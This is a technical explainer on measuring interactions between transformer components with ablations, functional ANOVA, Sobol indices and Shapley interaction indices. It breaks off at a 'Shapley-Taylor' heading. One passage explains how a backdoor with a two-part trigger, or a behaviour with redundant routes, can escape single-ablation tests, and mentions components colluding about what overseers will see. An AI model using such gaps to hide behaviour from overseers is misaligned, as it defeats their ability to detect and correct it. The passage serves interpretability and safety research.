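# Measuring higher-order interactions inside neural networks with functional ANOVA and Shapley interaction methods

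## Components, ablations and what counts as an interaction

Two parts of a system interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, two drugs that each lower blood pressure by ten points interact if together they lower it by thirty points rather than twenty. Statisticians and game theorists have several ways to measure this difference. Functional ANOVA splits a function into single-variable effects and joint effects. Shapley interaction indices take a rule for dividing a game's winnings among individual players and extend it to groups of players. Most of these methods began as tools for studying a model's inputs, such as the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. Since 2025, researchers have also applied them to the internal parts of language models to find out how those parts combine to produce an answer.

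That work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network. A standard experiment in the field disables one part and uses the size of the resulting change in output as a measure of that part's importance. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in a post on work they did mostly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out that anyone who does this without measuring interactions between parts is assuming that those interactions are zero.

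### The parts of a transformer

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the computation that follows as a running sum, called the residual stream, at each position in the text. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

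Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel and move information between positions. Each head computes a weight for each earlier token, then copies a transformed mixture of the information at those tokens to the current position. An MLP layer processes each position separately, passing its vector through a bank of nonlinear units called neurons. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still used as a test case, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines newer models, which each have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers combined, and hundreds of thousands of neurons.

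A single head may do several jobs, so researchers also work with a finer unit that they have to train. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that rewrites an activation (the vector at one place in the model) as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives the general form. An encoder turns the activation h into coefficients z = f(h), and a decoder rebuilds it as ĥ = b + Dz, where b is a constant vector and the columns of D are the directions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many coefficients at once. Each direction is an SAE feature, and researchers hope it stands for something a person could name, such as the language of the text.

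Heads, MLP layers and SAE features are all components: parts of the network that an experimenter can switch off or replace on their own.

Components add their outputs to a common stream, so their effects on the answer would also add up if everything downstream were linear. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that the interaction between a component and the routes that bypass it vanishes when the map from the stream to the measured output is affine (linear plus a constant) over the tested range. Otherwise, the interaction's possible size grows with the curvature of that map and with how far the experiment moves the component and its bypass. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, have a matching result for SAE features. Real transformers are far from affine. For example, an attention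 score is a product of two vectors computed from the stream, so if one head supplies the first vector and another head the second, neither has much effect alone.

### Switching a component off

A component has no output value that means "absent" to the rest of the network. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that anyone who removes a component therefore has to choose a substitute for its output. Three substitutes are common.

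Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on a different input, drawn at random. If the experimenter chooses that input deliberately, such as the same sentence with the names changed, the replacement is usually called activation patching.

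Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling remove different things, so the choice between them can change an interaction score considerably. Zero is an arbitrary value, and Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a component's average output as a constant offset. Mean ablation keeps that average and removes only what varies between inputs. For example, the mean-ablated output of a head that passes on a name still indicates that some name is present, but not which one. What mean ablation removes also depends on which sentences go into the average. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, which preserved the grammatical information but removed the answer. Resampling inserts a value that the component actually produces on another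 input, but that value also carries content from the other input.

An SAE's decoder never reconstructs the activation perfectly, so the procedure needs one more precaution for SAE features. Ma and colleagues subtract a feature's contribution (its coefficient times its direction) and leave the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part missing from the SAE's reconstruction. When every feature is kept, the activation is then exactly the original. If they had used the reconstruction instead, the measured effect would have included the SAE's error as well as the effect of removing the feature.

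### Coalitions and value functions

The terms for experiments on several components at once come from cooperative game theory, where players form groups and each group earns a payoff. Let N be the set of components under study. A coalition S is the subset of N that the experimenter leaves intact while ablating the others, and the value function v(S) is the measured output in that condition. So v(N) is the output of the unaltered model, and v(∅) is the output when all of N is ablated and the rest of the model still runs.

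Any output that reduces to a single number can serve as the value function. Wang and colleagues used the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer, averaged over many sentences. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treated attention heads in a few layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the players, set the heads outside S to zero, and took as v(S) the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions in American history. Ma and colleagues compute a separate value function for each prompt. The interaction between two components therefore depends on the output measure, the set of prompts and the type of ablation. For example, two heads can have exactly additive effects on the logits and still interact in their effects on the probabilities, because probabilities are a nonlinear function of the logits.

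### Two components

With two components A and B there are four coalitions, and the interaction is the second difference:

v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

The interaction between components A and B is the effect of A when B is intact, minus the effect of A when B is ablated. It is zero if B makes no difference to A's effect, in which case the two effects add. It is positive if the components contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions (synergy), and negative if they contribute less (redundancy). Logic gates are the simplest examples, and in the table 1 means the behaviour occurs, 0 means it does not, and the last row shows plain addition.

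| Rule | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the AND row, neither component does anything alone, so the whole output is interaction. In the OR row, each component is enough alone, so the separate contributions add up to 2 while the output stops at 1. XOR also has a negative second difference, so it counts as redundancy under the definition, even though its two components cancel each other. A negative score alone therefore cannot distinguish components that duplicate each other from components that interfere with each other.

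In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted connections inside language models into AND, OR and additive gates. They found that OR gates typically join backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often join paths for different functions that are all necessary.

When a paper measures drops from the intact model, redundancy has a positive sign, the opposite of its sign in the second difference. For example, removing either half of an OR leaves the output unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 1, so the joint drop exceeds the sum of the single drops. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use this convention for interactions between heads. Their numbers appear below with the sign reversed, to match the second difference.

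Ablating one component at a time can also mislead when components interact as an OR. Michel and colleagues (2019) tested BERT's 144 attention heads this way and found that most had little effect when removed individually. But *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review, explains that an idle head and a head with a duplicate would both show a small effect when ablated alone. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise warn that an SAE feature can look dispensable even when the model uses it.

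Both gates are a worry for safety researchers. A harmful behaviour with two independent routes survives the removal of either, so a search by single ablations finds neither route. A behaviour that needs two conditions at once, as a backdoor (a hidden response set off by a trigger) might, can be missed by the opposite kind of test, which starts from harmless operation and switches on one condition at a time, because the first three entries of the AND row are all zero. MacLeod and colleagues proposed, but did not test, measuring interactions on data that humans have supervised thoroughly and then watching for new ones in deployment, since a new interaction would be a qualitative change rather than a somewhat larger or smaller effect of a familiar part. They had in mind collusion, in which components jointly reason about what the overseers will see.

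### Three components and the Möbius coefficients

With a third component the second difference stops being a single number. Take the function

v = 2a + 4ab + 8abc

where a, b and c each equal 1 when the component is intact and 0 when it is ablated. Component a does something alone, b helps only if a is present, and c helps only if both of the others are.

| Intact components | v | Möbius coefficient m |
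|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| a | 2 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| a, b | 6 | 4 |
| a, c | 2 | 0 |
| b, c | 0 | 0 |
| a, b, c | 14 | 8 |

With c ablated, the second difference of a and b is 6 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 4. With c intact, it is 14 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 12. For b and c, it is 0 with a ablated and 8 with a intact. Both values are correct for each pair, so getting a single score per pair requires choosing a background or averaging over several.

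The Möbius coefficient chooses the empty background. It gives each set of components the part of the output that appears only when the whole set is intact and that no smaller subset accounts for:

m(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

Here |S| is the number of components in S, the order of the interaction. For one component the formula reduces to v(a) − v(∅), and for a pair it is the second difference with everything else ablated. For all three components of the example it gives

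m(abc) = 14 − 6 − 2 − 0 + 2 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 8

*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) lists a recursive property of these coefficients that gives the same 8. The interaction of a and b is 12 with c present and 4 with c absent, and the difference is 8. A third-order interaction is thus the amount by which a third component changes the interaction of the first two.

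The value of any coalition is the sum of the coefficients m over all its subsets, so v(ab) = 2 + 4 = 6. *shapiq* (2024), which presents a software library for Shapley interactions, notes that no other coefficients have this property. Game theorists call the coefficients m Harsanyi dividends. Expanded this way, the AND gate is ab, OR is a + b − ab, and XOR is a + b − 2ab.

Suppose an experimenter who does not know the formula ablates each component separately from the full model. Removing a takes the output from 14 to 0, removing b takes it to 2, and removing c takes it to 6. The drops of 14, 12 and 8 sum to 34, although the full output is only 14. Removing any member of a joint term destroys the whole term, so the sum counts that term once for each member: 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 8 × 3 = 34. Restoring each component separately to the fully ablated model gives too small a total. The gains are 2, 0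 and 0, which omit the 12 units that depend on combinations.

Redundancy reverses the first of these errors, because the single drops of an OR sum to 0 although its output is 1. MacLeod and colleagues recommend ablating a group of components together and comparing the resulting drop with the sum of the single drops, which takes little compute. A mismatch proves that the group contains some interaction but does not locate it, and a match does not rule interactions out. For example, if a system adds the output of an AND of two components to the output of an OR of two others, the single drops are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the joint drop is 2. The sum of the single drops equals the joint drop even though the components within each gate interact.

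### The IOI circuit

Most later experiments on interacting heads use one task in GPT-2 small, indirect object identification (IOI). The model sees "John and Mary went to the shop; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this ability to a circuit (a subset of components responsible for a behaviour) of 26 attention heads. The early heads detect that "John" has occurred twice and pass on its position. At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that signal to steer three name mover heads away from "John". The name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two negative name mover heads make the name they attend to less likely, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. The last eight heads are backup name movers, which in the original account do not normally move the name but take over when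 the name movers are removed.

Wang and colleagues found the backups when they ablated all three name movers at once to check for missed copies. The intact model had scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 percent of 100,000 sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56, and the joint ablation reduced that difference by only 5 percent. They guessed that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so rewards spare capacity. Even with the backups included, the circuit is incomplete. A greedy search found groups of heads whose removal left the circuit and the full model as much as 3.09 apart in logit difference, and these groups usually included heads from more than one of the named roles.

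Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the backup heads again in 2026 and found that some of them do contribute more once the name movers are ablated. The clearest case is head 2 in layer 10. Ablating it lowers the logit difference by 0.05 while the name movers are intact and by 0.31 once they are ablated, a second difference of −0.26. Head 2 in layer 11 hurts the task while the name movers are intact (−0.36) and helps once they are ablated (+0.24). But of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, three have about the same effect in both conditions, with interactions of at most 0.02 in size. The two studies used different tests. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and identified backup heads by their direct effect on the logits, whereas Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched in activations from another prompt and also counted indirect effects.

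## Functional ANOVA, Sobol indices and Friedman's H-statistic

The second difference of two components can change with the state of a third. The Möbius coefficient handles this by ablating all the other components, while functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) averages over their states. Functional ANOVA splits a function into a constant, one effect for each variable, and one joint effect for each set of two or more variables. Rahman (2014), in *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures*, traces the idea to Wassily Hoeffding's work in the 1940s. Ilya Sobol based measures of importance on it in the early 1990s, and Charles Stone used it in 1994 to estimate unknown functions from data, including data whose variables depend on one another.

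### Effects by averaging and subtraction

Averaging requires a probability distribution over the variables. In an ablation experiment the simplest variables are the 0-or-1 switches used earlier, one for each component. The simplest distribution is a fair coin toss for each switch, which makes the switches independent. Write E[v] for the average of v over all the tosses, and E[v | a] for the average with switch a held fixed. The terms then come out one order at a time:

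g(∅) = E[v]

g(a) = E[v | a] − g(∅)

g(ab) = E[v | a, b] − g(a) − g(b) − g(∅)

We compute the term for a larger set the same way, by holding all the switches in the set fixed, averaging over the rest, and subtracting the terms of every smaller subset.

In the earlier example, v = 2a + 4ab + 8abc, the average of v over the eight coalitions is 3, so g(∅) = 3. With a intact, the four possible outputs are 2, 6, 2 and 14, which average 6, and with a ablated they are all 0. So g(a) is +3 when a is intact and −3 when it is ablated. The same calculation gives ±2 for b and ±1 for c.

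For the pair a and b, the average output is 10 with both intact, 2 with only a intact, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the constant and the two single effects leaves 10 − 3 − 3 − 2 = 2 when both are intact, −2 when only one is, and +2 when neither is. The table lists each term's value when all its members are intact, next to the Möbius coefficient of the same set.

| Set | ANOVA term | Variance of the term | Möbius coefficient |
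|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| b | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a, b | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| a, c | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b, c | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a, b, c | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The ANOVA terms and the constant add up to 14, the output of the intact model. The Möbius coefficients also add up to 14, but they distribute it very differently. Components b and c have a Möbius coefficient of zero because they don't interact when a is ablated. Their ANOVA term is 1 because they do interact when a is intact, which is half the time. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) proves that both columns come from the same recursion and differ only in the reference distribution. Fixing every absent variable at one baseline value gives the Möbius coefficients, and averaging over a distribution of values gives the ANOVA terms.

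### Why the variances add up

Rahman states the property that the decomposition depends on: every term except the constant averages to zero over any one of its variables, whatever values the others take. For example, with a kept intact, g(ab) is +2 or −2 depending on b, so its average over b is 0.

Any two different terms are therefore orthogonal, meaning that their product averages to zero. Some variable belongs to one term's set and not the other's, and averaging the product over that variable first gives zero. Orthogonal terms have zero covariance, so the variance of v is the sum of the variances of its terms. Here the total variance is 21, with 14 from single effects, 6 from pairs and 1 from the triple.

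These shares depend on the probability of keeping each component. When it is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the total variance rises to about 28, and single effects account for 93 percent of it instead of 67 percent. The function is the same, but most coalitions now lack at most one component, so joint ablations get little weight in the average. A model can therefore look almost additive near its intact state and still contain large interactions.

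### Sobol indices

A Sobol index is a share of this variance. In *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, Owen and Prieur (2016) define two such indices for any set of variables. The lower index adds up the variances of all terms that involve only variables in the set. The upper index adds up the variances of all terms that involve at least one variable in the set. For a single component, the lower index measures its effect alone, and the upper index also includes every interaction it takes part in.

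In the example, component a has a lower index of 9/21 and an upper index of 15/21. For b the two are 4/21 and 10/21, and for c they are 1/21 and 4/21. Most of what c contributes to the variance therefore comes from its interactions. The upper indices sum to 29/21, more than the whole, because each interaction counts once for every member. (The Shapley value, which divides each interaction equally among its members, falls between the two indices.)

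Sobol indices lose the sign of an interaction because they are computed from variances, which square each term. When the two inputs are independent fair coin tosses, an AND gate and an OR gate both have a variance of 3/16, and the pair term supplies a third of it in each, so these shares can't distinguish synergy from redundancy. An XOR gate is still identifiable because its pair term supplies all of the variance. Recovering the sign requires keeping the ANOVA terms themselves.

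### The link to Fourier coefficients

For switches with fair coin tosses the terms have a particularly simple form. Replace each switch by a sign: x = +1 if a is intact and −1 if it is ablated, and likewise y for b and z for c. The example becomes

v = 3 + 3x + 2y + z + 2xy + xz + yz + xyz

This is the Fourier expansion of v. Each product of signs is a parity function, which is +1 if an even number of the set's components are ablated and −1 if an odd number are. Its coefficient is v multiplied by that function, averaged over all coalitions. Since x, y and z each average to zero, every product satisfies the zero-average condition. Only one decomposition can satisfy that condition, so the Fourier terms are the ANOVA terms, and each squared coefficient is the variance of its term.

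The Fourier coefficient of a pair is a quarter of its second difference averaged over all backgrounds. Unlike the variance, it keeps the sign. The second difference of a and b was 4 with c ablated and 12 with c intact, which averages to 8, so the coefficient is 2. For b and c the second differences were 0 and 8, so the coefficient is 1. If the odds of keeping and ablating are unequal, x no longer averages to zero, and the plain parity functions are no longer the ANOVA terms.

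### Partial dependence and the H-statistic

In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu used partial dependence functions to define a test for interactions in a fitted prediction model. The partial dependence of a model on some variables is its average output when those variables are fixed at chosen values and the rest take values from the data. To estimate it at one point, an analyst sets those variables to the chosen values in every row of the data set, runs the model on each altered row and averages the outputs. With N rows, estimating the function at every row's values takes up to N² runs.

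If two variables do not interact, their joint partial dependence is the sum of the two separate ones, once all three are shifted to average zero. The H-statistic measures the failure of that equality:

H²(jk) = average of (F(jk) − F(j) − F(k))² / average of F(jk)²

Here F(jk) is the joint partial dependence of variables j and k, and F(j) and F(k) are their individual partial dependences. A value of 0 means that j and k do not interact.

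For independent variables, the numerator is the variance of the ANOVA pair term. The denominator is that variance plus the variances of the two single effects. In the running example this gives:

| Pair | Interaction variance | Denominator | H² | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 4 | 17 | 4/17 (0.24) | 4/21 (0.19) |
| a, c | 1 | 11 | 1/11 (0.09) | 1/21 (0.05) |
| b, c | 1 | 6 | 1/6 (0.17) | 1/21 (0.05) |

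The last two pairs have the same interaction variance, but H² is nearly twice as high for b and c as for a and c, only because b has a smaller effect of its own than a does. Ranking pairs by H² therefore partly ranks them by how little their members do separately. Friedman and Popescu pointed out that an interaction can be statistically significant without having much influence on the output. To measure influence, they recommended dividing by the total variance instead, as in the last column.

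The problem is worst for variables that have no effect, because the numerator and denominator are then both close to zero and small errors in the fitted model determine the ratio. This may explain a result in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), which tested the statistic on artificial data with a known interaction between the first two variables. The H-statistic missed that pair and ranked highest two pairs made up of variables absent from the true formula.

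Friedman and Popescu also defined a version for one variable against all the others. It takes the part of the function that is neither an effect of that variable alone nor a function of the remaining variables, and divides its variance by the total variance. In the example, components a and b each score 6/21 and c scores 3/21. This version is a useful first screen because the 144 heads of GPT-2 small need only 144 scores, compared with 10,296 for all pairs. A third version measures the joint effect of three variables beyond their individual and pairwise effects, which is 1/21 here. It can distinguish a variable that interacts separately with two others from one that takes part in a joint interaction of all three.

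A fitted model will show some interaction by chance, so Friedman and Popescu calibrated the H-statistic with artificial data. They fit a model that has no interactions, add its shuffled errors back to its predictions to make new data sets, refit the full model to each one, and record the values of H. The H from the real data has to be clearly larger than these values to count as evidence of an interaction. In an ablation experiment the function is the network itself, so there is no error from fitting a model, but sampling only some of the coalitions and prompts still adds noise.

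### When the variables are correlated

Ablation switches are independent because the experimenter sets them. Attention heads, however, read from the same residual stream, so their outputs tend to be correlated across prompts. An ANOVA over the activations themselves must account for this correlation.

Owen and Prieur give an example in which the standard recipe goes wrong. Let x and y be normally distributed variables with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and let f = x + y, which has no interaction. With x fixed, the average of y is 0.5x, so the recipe gives x an effect of 1.5x. By the same reasoning, it gives y an effect of 1.5y. These effects add up to 1.5x + 1.5y instead of x + y, so the recipe adds a pair term of −0.5x − 0.5y to make up the difference. This apparent interaction comes entirely from the correlation. The three terms have variances of 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75, which add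 up to 5.25, although the variance of f is 3.

Partial dependence avoids the phantom term because it draws y from its overall distribution whatever the value of x. Fumagalli and colleagues show that a linear function then has no interaction term. But breaking the correlation between x and y also means evaluating the model on combinations of values that never occur. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, point out that two models can agree on all realistic data and still get different explanations because they behave differently on unrealistic data.

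The zero-average property also fails. Hiabu and colleagues decompose x + y + 2xy, where x and y have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. The decomposition has a constant of 2r, single effects of x − 2r and y − 2r, and a pair term of 2xy + 2r. When r = 0.3, each single effect averages −0.6 and the pair term averages 1.2.

Drawing y from its distribution given x and drawing it independently of x are both legitimate, but they measure different things. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the model P + 2Q, where Q is P plus random noise. If P is drawn independently of Q, the effect of Q is 2Q. If P keeps its usual relation to Q, the effect also includes the expected value of P given Q. The first result describes what happens when someone sets Q by hand, and the second describes what someone observing Q could predict. Ablation sets activations by hand, so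 it is closer to independent sampling and can likewise produce unrealistic combinations of values.

### Generalized functional ANOVA

Giles Hooker proposed a decomposition in 2007 that accounts for the correlations without producing phantom interactions. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, formulate it as an optimisation problem. It has one term for each set of variables, chosen so that the sum of the terms fits f as closely as possible, with errors weighted by how often each combination of values occurs. Each term must be orthogonal to every function of any smaller subset of its variables, so a pair term contains nothing a single variable could explain. For the sum of two correlated variables above, the terms x, y and a pair term of zero meet every requirement.

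The constraint applies only to nested sets of variables. Rahman shows that all terms other than the constant still average to zero, but the effects of two different variables can remain correlated. The terms therefore depend on one another and have to be solved for together rather than one order at a time. The variance of f also includes covariances between terms, and the analyst has to decide how to assign them. In the example, the variance of 3 consists of 1 from x, 1 from y and 1 from their covariance.

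Sharing out covariances can give absurd results, such as the negative importances that Owen and Prieur object to. Suppose f = x + 3y, where x and y each have variance 1 and their correlation is −0.5. The covariance of x with 3y is −1.5, and adding this to the variance of x gives x an importance of −0.5. A variable that f doesn't depend on would score 0 and rank above x.

Mathematicians have also had to work out when the decomposition exists and is unique. Owen and Prieur describe an early sufficient condition, which requires the joint density to be at least some fixed fraction of what it would be if the groups of variables were independent. This rules out holes in the data, and even ordinary correlated normal variables fail the condition. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, replaced it with two milder conditions.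 One excludes cases where some of the variables exactly determine others. The other limits how strongly groups of variables can depend on one another, using a matrix of the maximum correlations between functions of the groups. Two normal variables meet both conditions unless they are perfectly correlated.

A transformer can still violate the condition on exact dependence. A head's output is a fixed function of its input streams, so the theorem does not apply if the variables under study include both the output and all of those inputs.

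In 2026, Ferrere and colleagues gave an explicit formula for the building blocks of each term. Each block is a product of polynomials that each integrate to zero, one for each variable in a set, divided by the joint density of those variables. Dividing by the density makes the block orthogonal to any function of fewer of those variables. When an analyst averages the product of the block and such a function, the density in the average cancels the density in the denominator. The remaining integral is zero because at least one polynomial depends on a variable that the function does not use. With these building blocks, computing the decomposition only requires fitting their coefficients by least squares.

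In tests of a simple version on six data sets with 8 to 81 variables, single and pair effects together reproduced 85 to 100 percent of the variance in the predictions of neural networks and other models. All six data sets were tabular, such as house prices and bike rentals, so the result provides little evidence about activations in a language model. The proof also assumes that the variables lie in a bounded box, where their density is bounded above and never gets close to zero. SAE features fit these assumptions poorly, because most of them are exactly zero on most tokens and so have no ordinary density.

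One could treat such features as on or off. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) handles variables with a finite number of values and any pattern of dependence. When some combinations of values never occur, however, the decomposition is no longer unique, a problem that the paper says affects every ANOVA-like method. If two features are never on together, their product is zero on every observed input, so adding any multiple of it to the function doesn't contradict the data. For example, ordinary text could not show whether a feature for French and a feature for Korean interact if they never fire on the same token. An experimenter would have to switch both on by hand. The exact method also requires solving a linear system with one unknown for every combination of values, which is feasible only for small numbers of variables.

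### Resampling parts of a model

MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris adapted these ideas to resample ablation. The mathematics applies to functions of several inputs, so to cover internal components they treat the network as a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the prompt. Resampling a head then means giving a different prompt to the paths that pass through that head.

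Resampling two components, unlike zero-ablating them, requires a choice between drawing both replacement values from the same other prompt, which preserves any correlation between them, and drawing them from two different prompts, which removes it. *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, 2023) uses both methods. Its basic example is the product f(x, y) = xy. Suppose x averages 2 and y averages 3 across prompts, their covariance is 1, and x = 5 and y = 4 on the prompt of interest.

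| Values fed into f | Average output |
|---|---|
| original x, original y | 20 |
| original x, resampled y | 15 |
| resampled x, original y | 8 |
| both resampled, from the same prompt | 7 |
| both resampled, from different prompts | 6 |

The baseline is the average output on real prompts, which is 7. The effect of x is measured at a typical y, so it is 15 − 6 = 9, and the effect of y is 8 − 6 = 2. The interaction is whatever remains of the original output:

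20 − 7 − 9 − 2 = 2

For the product function, this remainder equals (x − average x) × (y − average y) − covariance, here 3 × 1 − 1 = 2. Mathematicians call it the Wick product. It measures how much the product of the two deviations exceeds its average, which is the covariance. MacLeod and colleagues define the same remainder for any function f and call it the generalized Wick product.

An ordinary second difference gives a different answer from the Wick product. It is 20 − 15 − 8 + 7 = 4 if both replacement values come from one prompt, and 3 if they come from two prompts. Averaged over all prompts, these two versions are 2 and 1, whereas the Wick product always averages to zero. When the variables are independent, all three equal the ANOVA pair term. When the variables are correlated, the Wick product of a linear function is still zero, so the phantom interaction in Owen and Prieur's example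 does not appear. However, the Wick product lacks some properties of an ANOVA term. In the example, it averages −1 instead of zero when y is held at one value and x is resampled, so the terms are not orthogonal and their variances need not sum to the total variance.

The Wick product averages to zero, so its average cannot serve as an overall score for a pair of components. MacLeod and colleagues instead propose the generalized covariance, the average output when both values come from the same prompt minus the average when they come from different prompts. In the example, it is 7 − 6 = 1, the covariance of x and y. It requires only two averages, but it misses any interaction between independent variables. If x and y were independent, the generalized covariance of xy would be zero, even though each variable's effect depends on the other. A score of zero can therefore mean either that f adds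 the two effects or that the two values are independent across prompts.

Higher-order interactions take a lot of computation because the decomposition of the average output has one term, the generalized cumulant, for every way of dividing the variables into groups that share a prompt. Three variables can be divided in 5 ways, four in 15 and ten in 115,975, compared with 1,024 coalitions for ten components. MacLeod and colleagues expected only the pair terms to be easy to compute in practice. They did not run the method on a network, but they interpreted Wang and colleagues' backup-head experiment as a rough estimate of one generalized covariance, between the inputs to the name movers and the inputs to their backups.

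## Shapley interaction indices and how they differ

Functional ANOVA describes how an output varies across many coalitions. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as an answer to a different question, how players should divide a payoff they earn together. Later extensions of the Shapley value to groups of players can give different scores for the same pair.

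### The Shapley value

Suppose an experimenter ablates every component and then restores them one at a time in random order. A component's contribution is the change in output when it is restored, and its Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders. In the running example, v = 2a + 4ab + 8abc, component c contributes 8 if it is restored last and nothing otherwise. It is last in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 2.67. The Shapley values of a and b are 6.67 and 4.67, and the three add up to 14, the full output.

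Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, present a proof that only the Shapley value satisfies all four of the following axioms. Efficiency requires the values to add up to the difference between the full output and the fully ablated output. Symmetry requires equal values for players who are interchangeable in every coalition. The dummy axiom requires that a player who adds the same amount to every coalition gets that amount. Linearity requires that if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

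The proof starts with a game that is worth 1 when every member of some set T is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside T never change the payoff, so they get 0. The members of T are interchangeable and their values must add up to 1, so each gets 1/|T|. Any value function is a sum of such games (plus a constant), weighted by its Möbius coefficients, so linearity settles every other case:

Shapley value of i = sum over all sets T containing i of m(T) / |T|

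The Shapley value thus divides every interaction equally among its members. Component a gets its own 2, half of the 4 it shares with b, and a third of the 8 that arises only when all three components are present.

This division hides the interactions. The two components each get a Shapley value of 1/2 in an AND gate, an OR gate, and the additive rule v = a/2 + b/2. In an XOR gate, both get 0, although switching either one always changes the output. To tell these cases apart, we also need scores for pairs and larger sets.

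### The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens defined two interaction scores in 1999. Both average the second difference of a pair over the possible states of the other components, but they weight those states differently. The Banzhaf interaction index weights all states equally, while the Shapley interaction index gives the same total weight to each possible number of intact components. With 20 other components, the Banzhaf index depends mostly on states with about ten intact, because most states are of that kind. The Shapley interaction index gives as much weight to the single state with none intact as to all the states with ten intact combined.

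Write s and t for the sizes of S and T. In Möbius coefficients the two indices are:

Shapley interaction index of S = sum over all sets T containing S of m(T) / (t − s + 1)

Banzhaf interaction index of S = sum over all sets T containing S of m(T) / 2^(t − s)

In the running example, the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices both average the second differences of a and b (4 with c ablated, 12 with c intact) to get 8, and both give 4 for each of the other two pairs. With three components, they always agree on pairs because only one other component can vary. They first differ on a four-way interaction, where the Shapley interaction index gives each pair a third of the coefficient and the Banzhaf index gives each pair a quarter. The Banzhaf index of a pair is four times its Fourier coefficient, which links it directly to functional ANOVA.

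Both indices satisfy versions of linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, but so do many others. Grabisch and Roubens therefore added a recursive axiom, which requires the score of a pair to equal the value of one member when the other is always present, minus its value when the other is always absent. In the example, a has a Shapley value of 10 if b is always intact and 2 if b is always ablated, so the pair scores 8.

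Once the recursive axiom holds, the values of single players determine the interaction values of all larger sets. Requiring efficiency for single players gives the Shapley interaction index. The Banzhaf index instead satisfies 2-efficiency, which means that when two players are merged into one, the new player's value is the sum of theirs. For example, the Banzhaf values of a and b are 6 and 4, and merging them gives a component with value 10. Their Shapley values add up to 11.33, but the merged component's Shapley value is 10. 2-efficiency is an advantage when the boundaries between components are partly a matter of choice.

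Critics have argued that the recursive axiom exists only to force a unique answer. Gevaert and Saeys describe a more intuitive replacement from 2006, an axiom about groups whose members have no effect unless all of them are present. Such a group behaves like a single player, so the axiom requires its interaction score to equal the value that player would have.

The scores of these two indices do not add up to the output. In the running example, the game is worth 14, but the Shapley interaction scores of all seven sets total 38 and the Banzhaf scores total 36. Gevaert and Saeys point out that this makes sense in game theory, where the Shapley values already divide the whole value among the players and the interaction scores are extra information. Someone explaining a model, however, usually wants to divide the output itself between single effects and joint effects.

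### Shapley-Taylor

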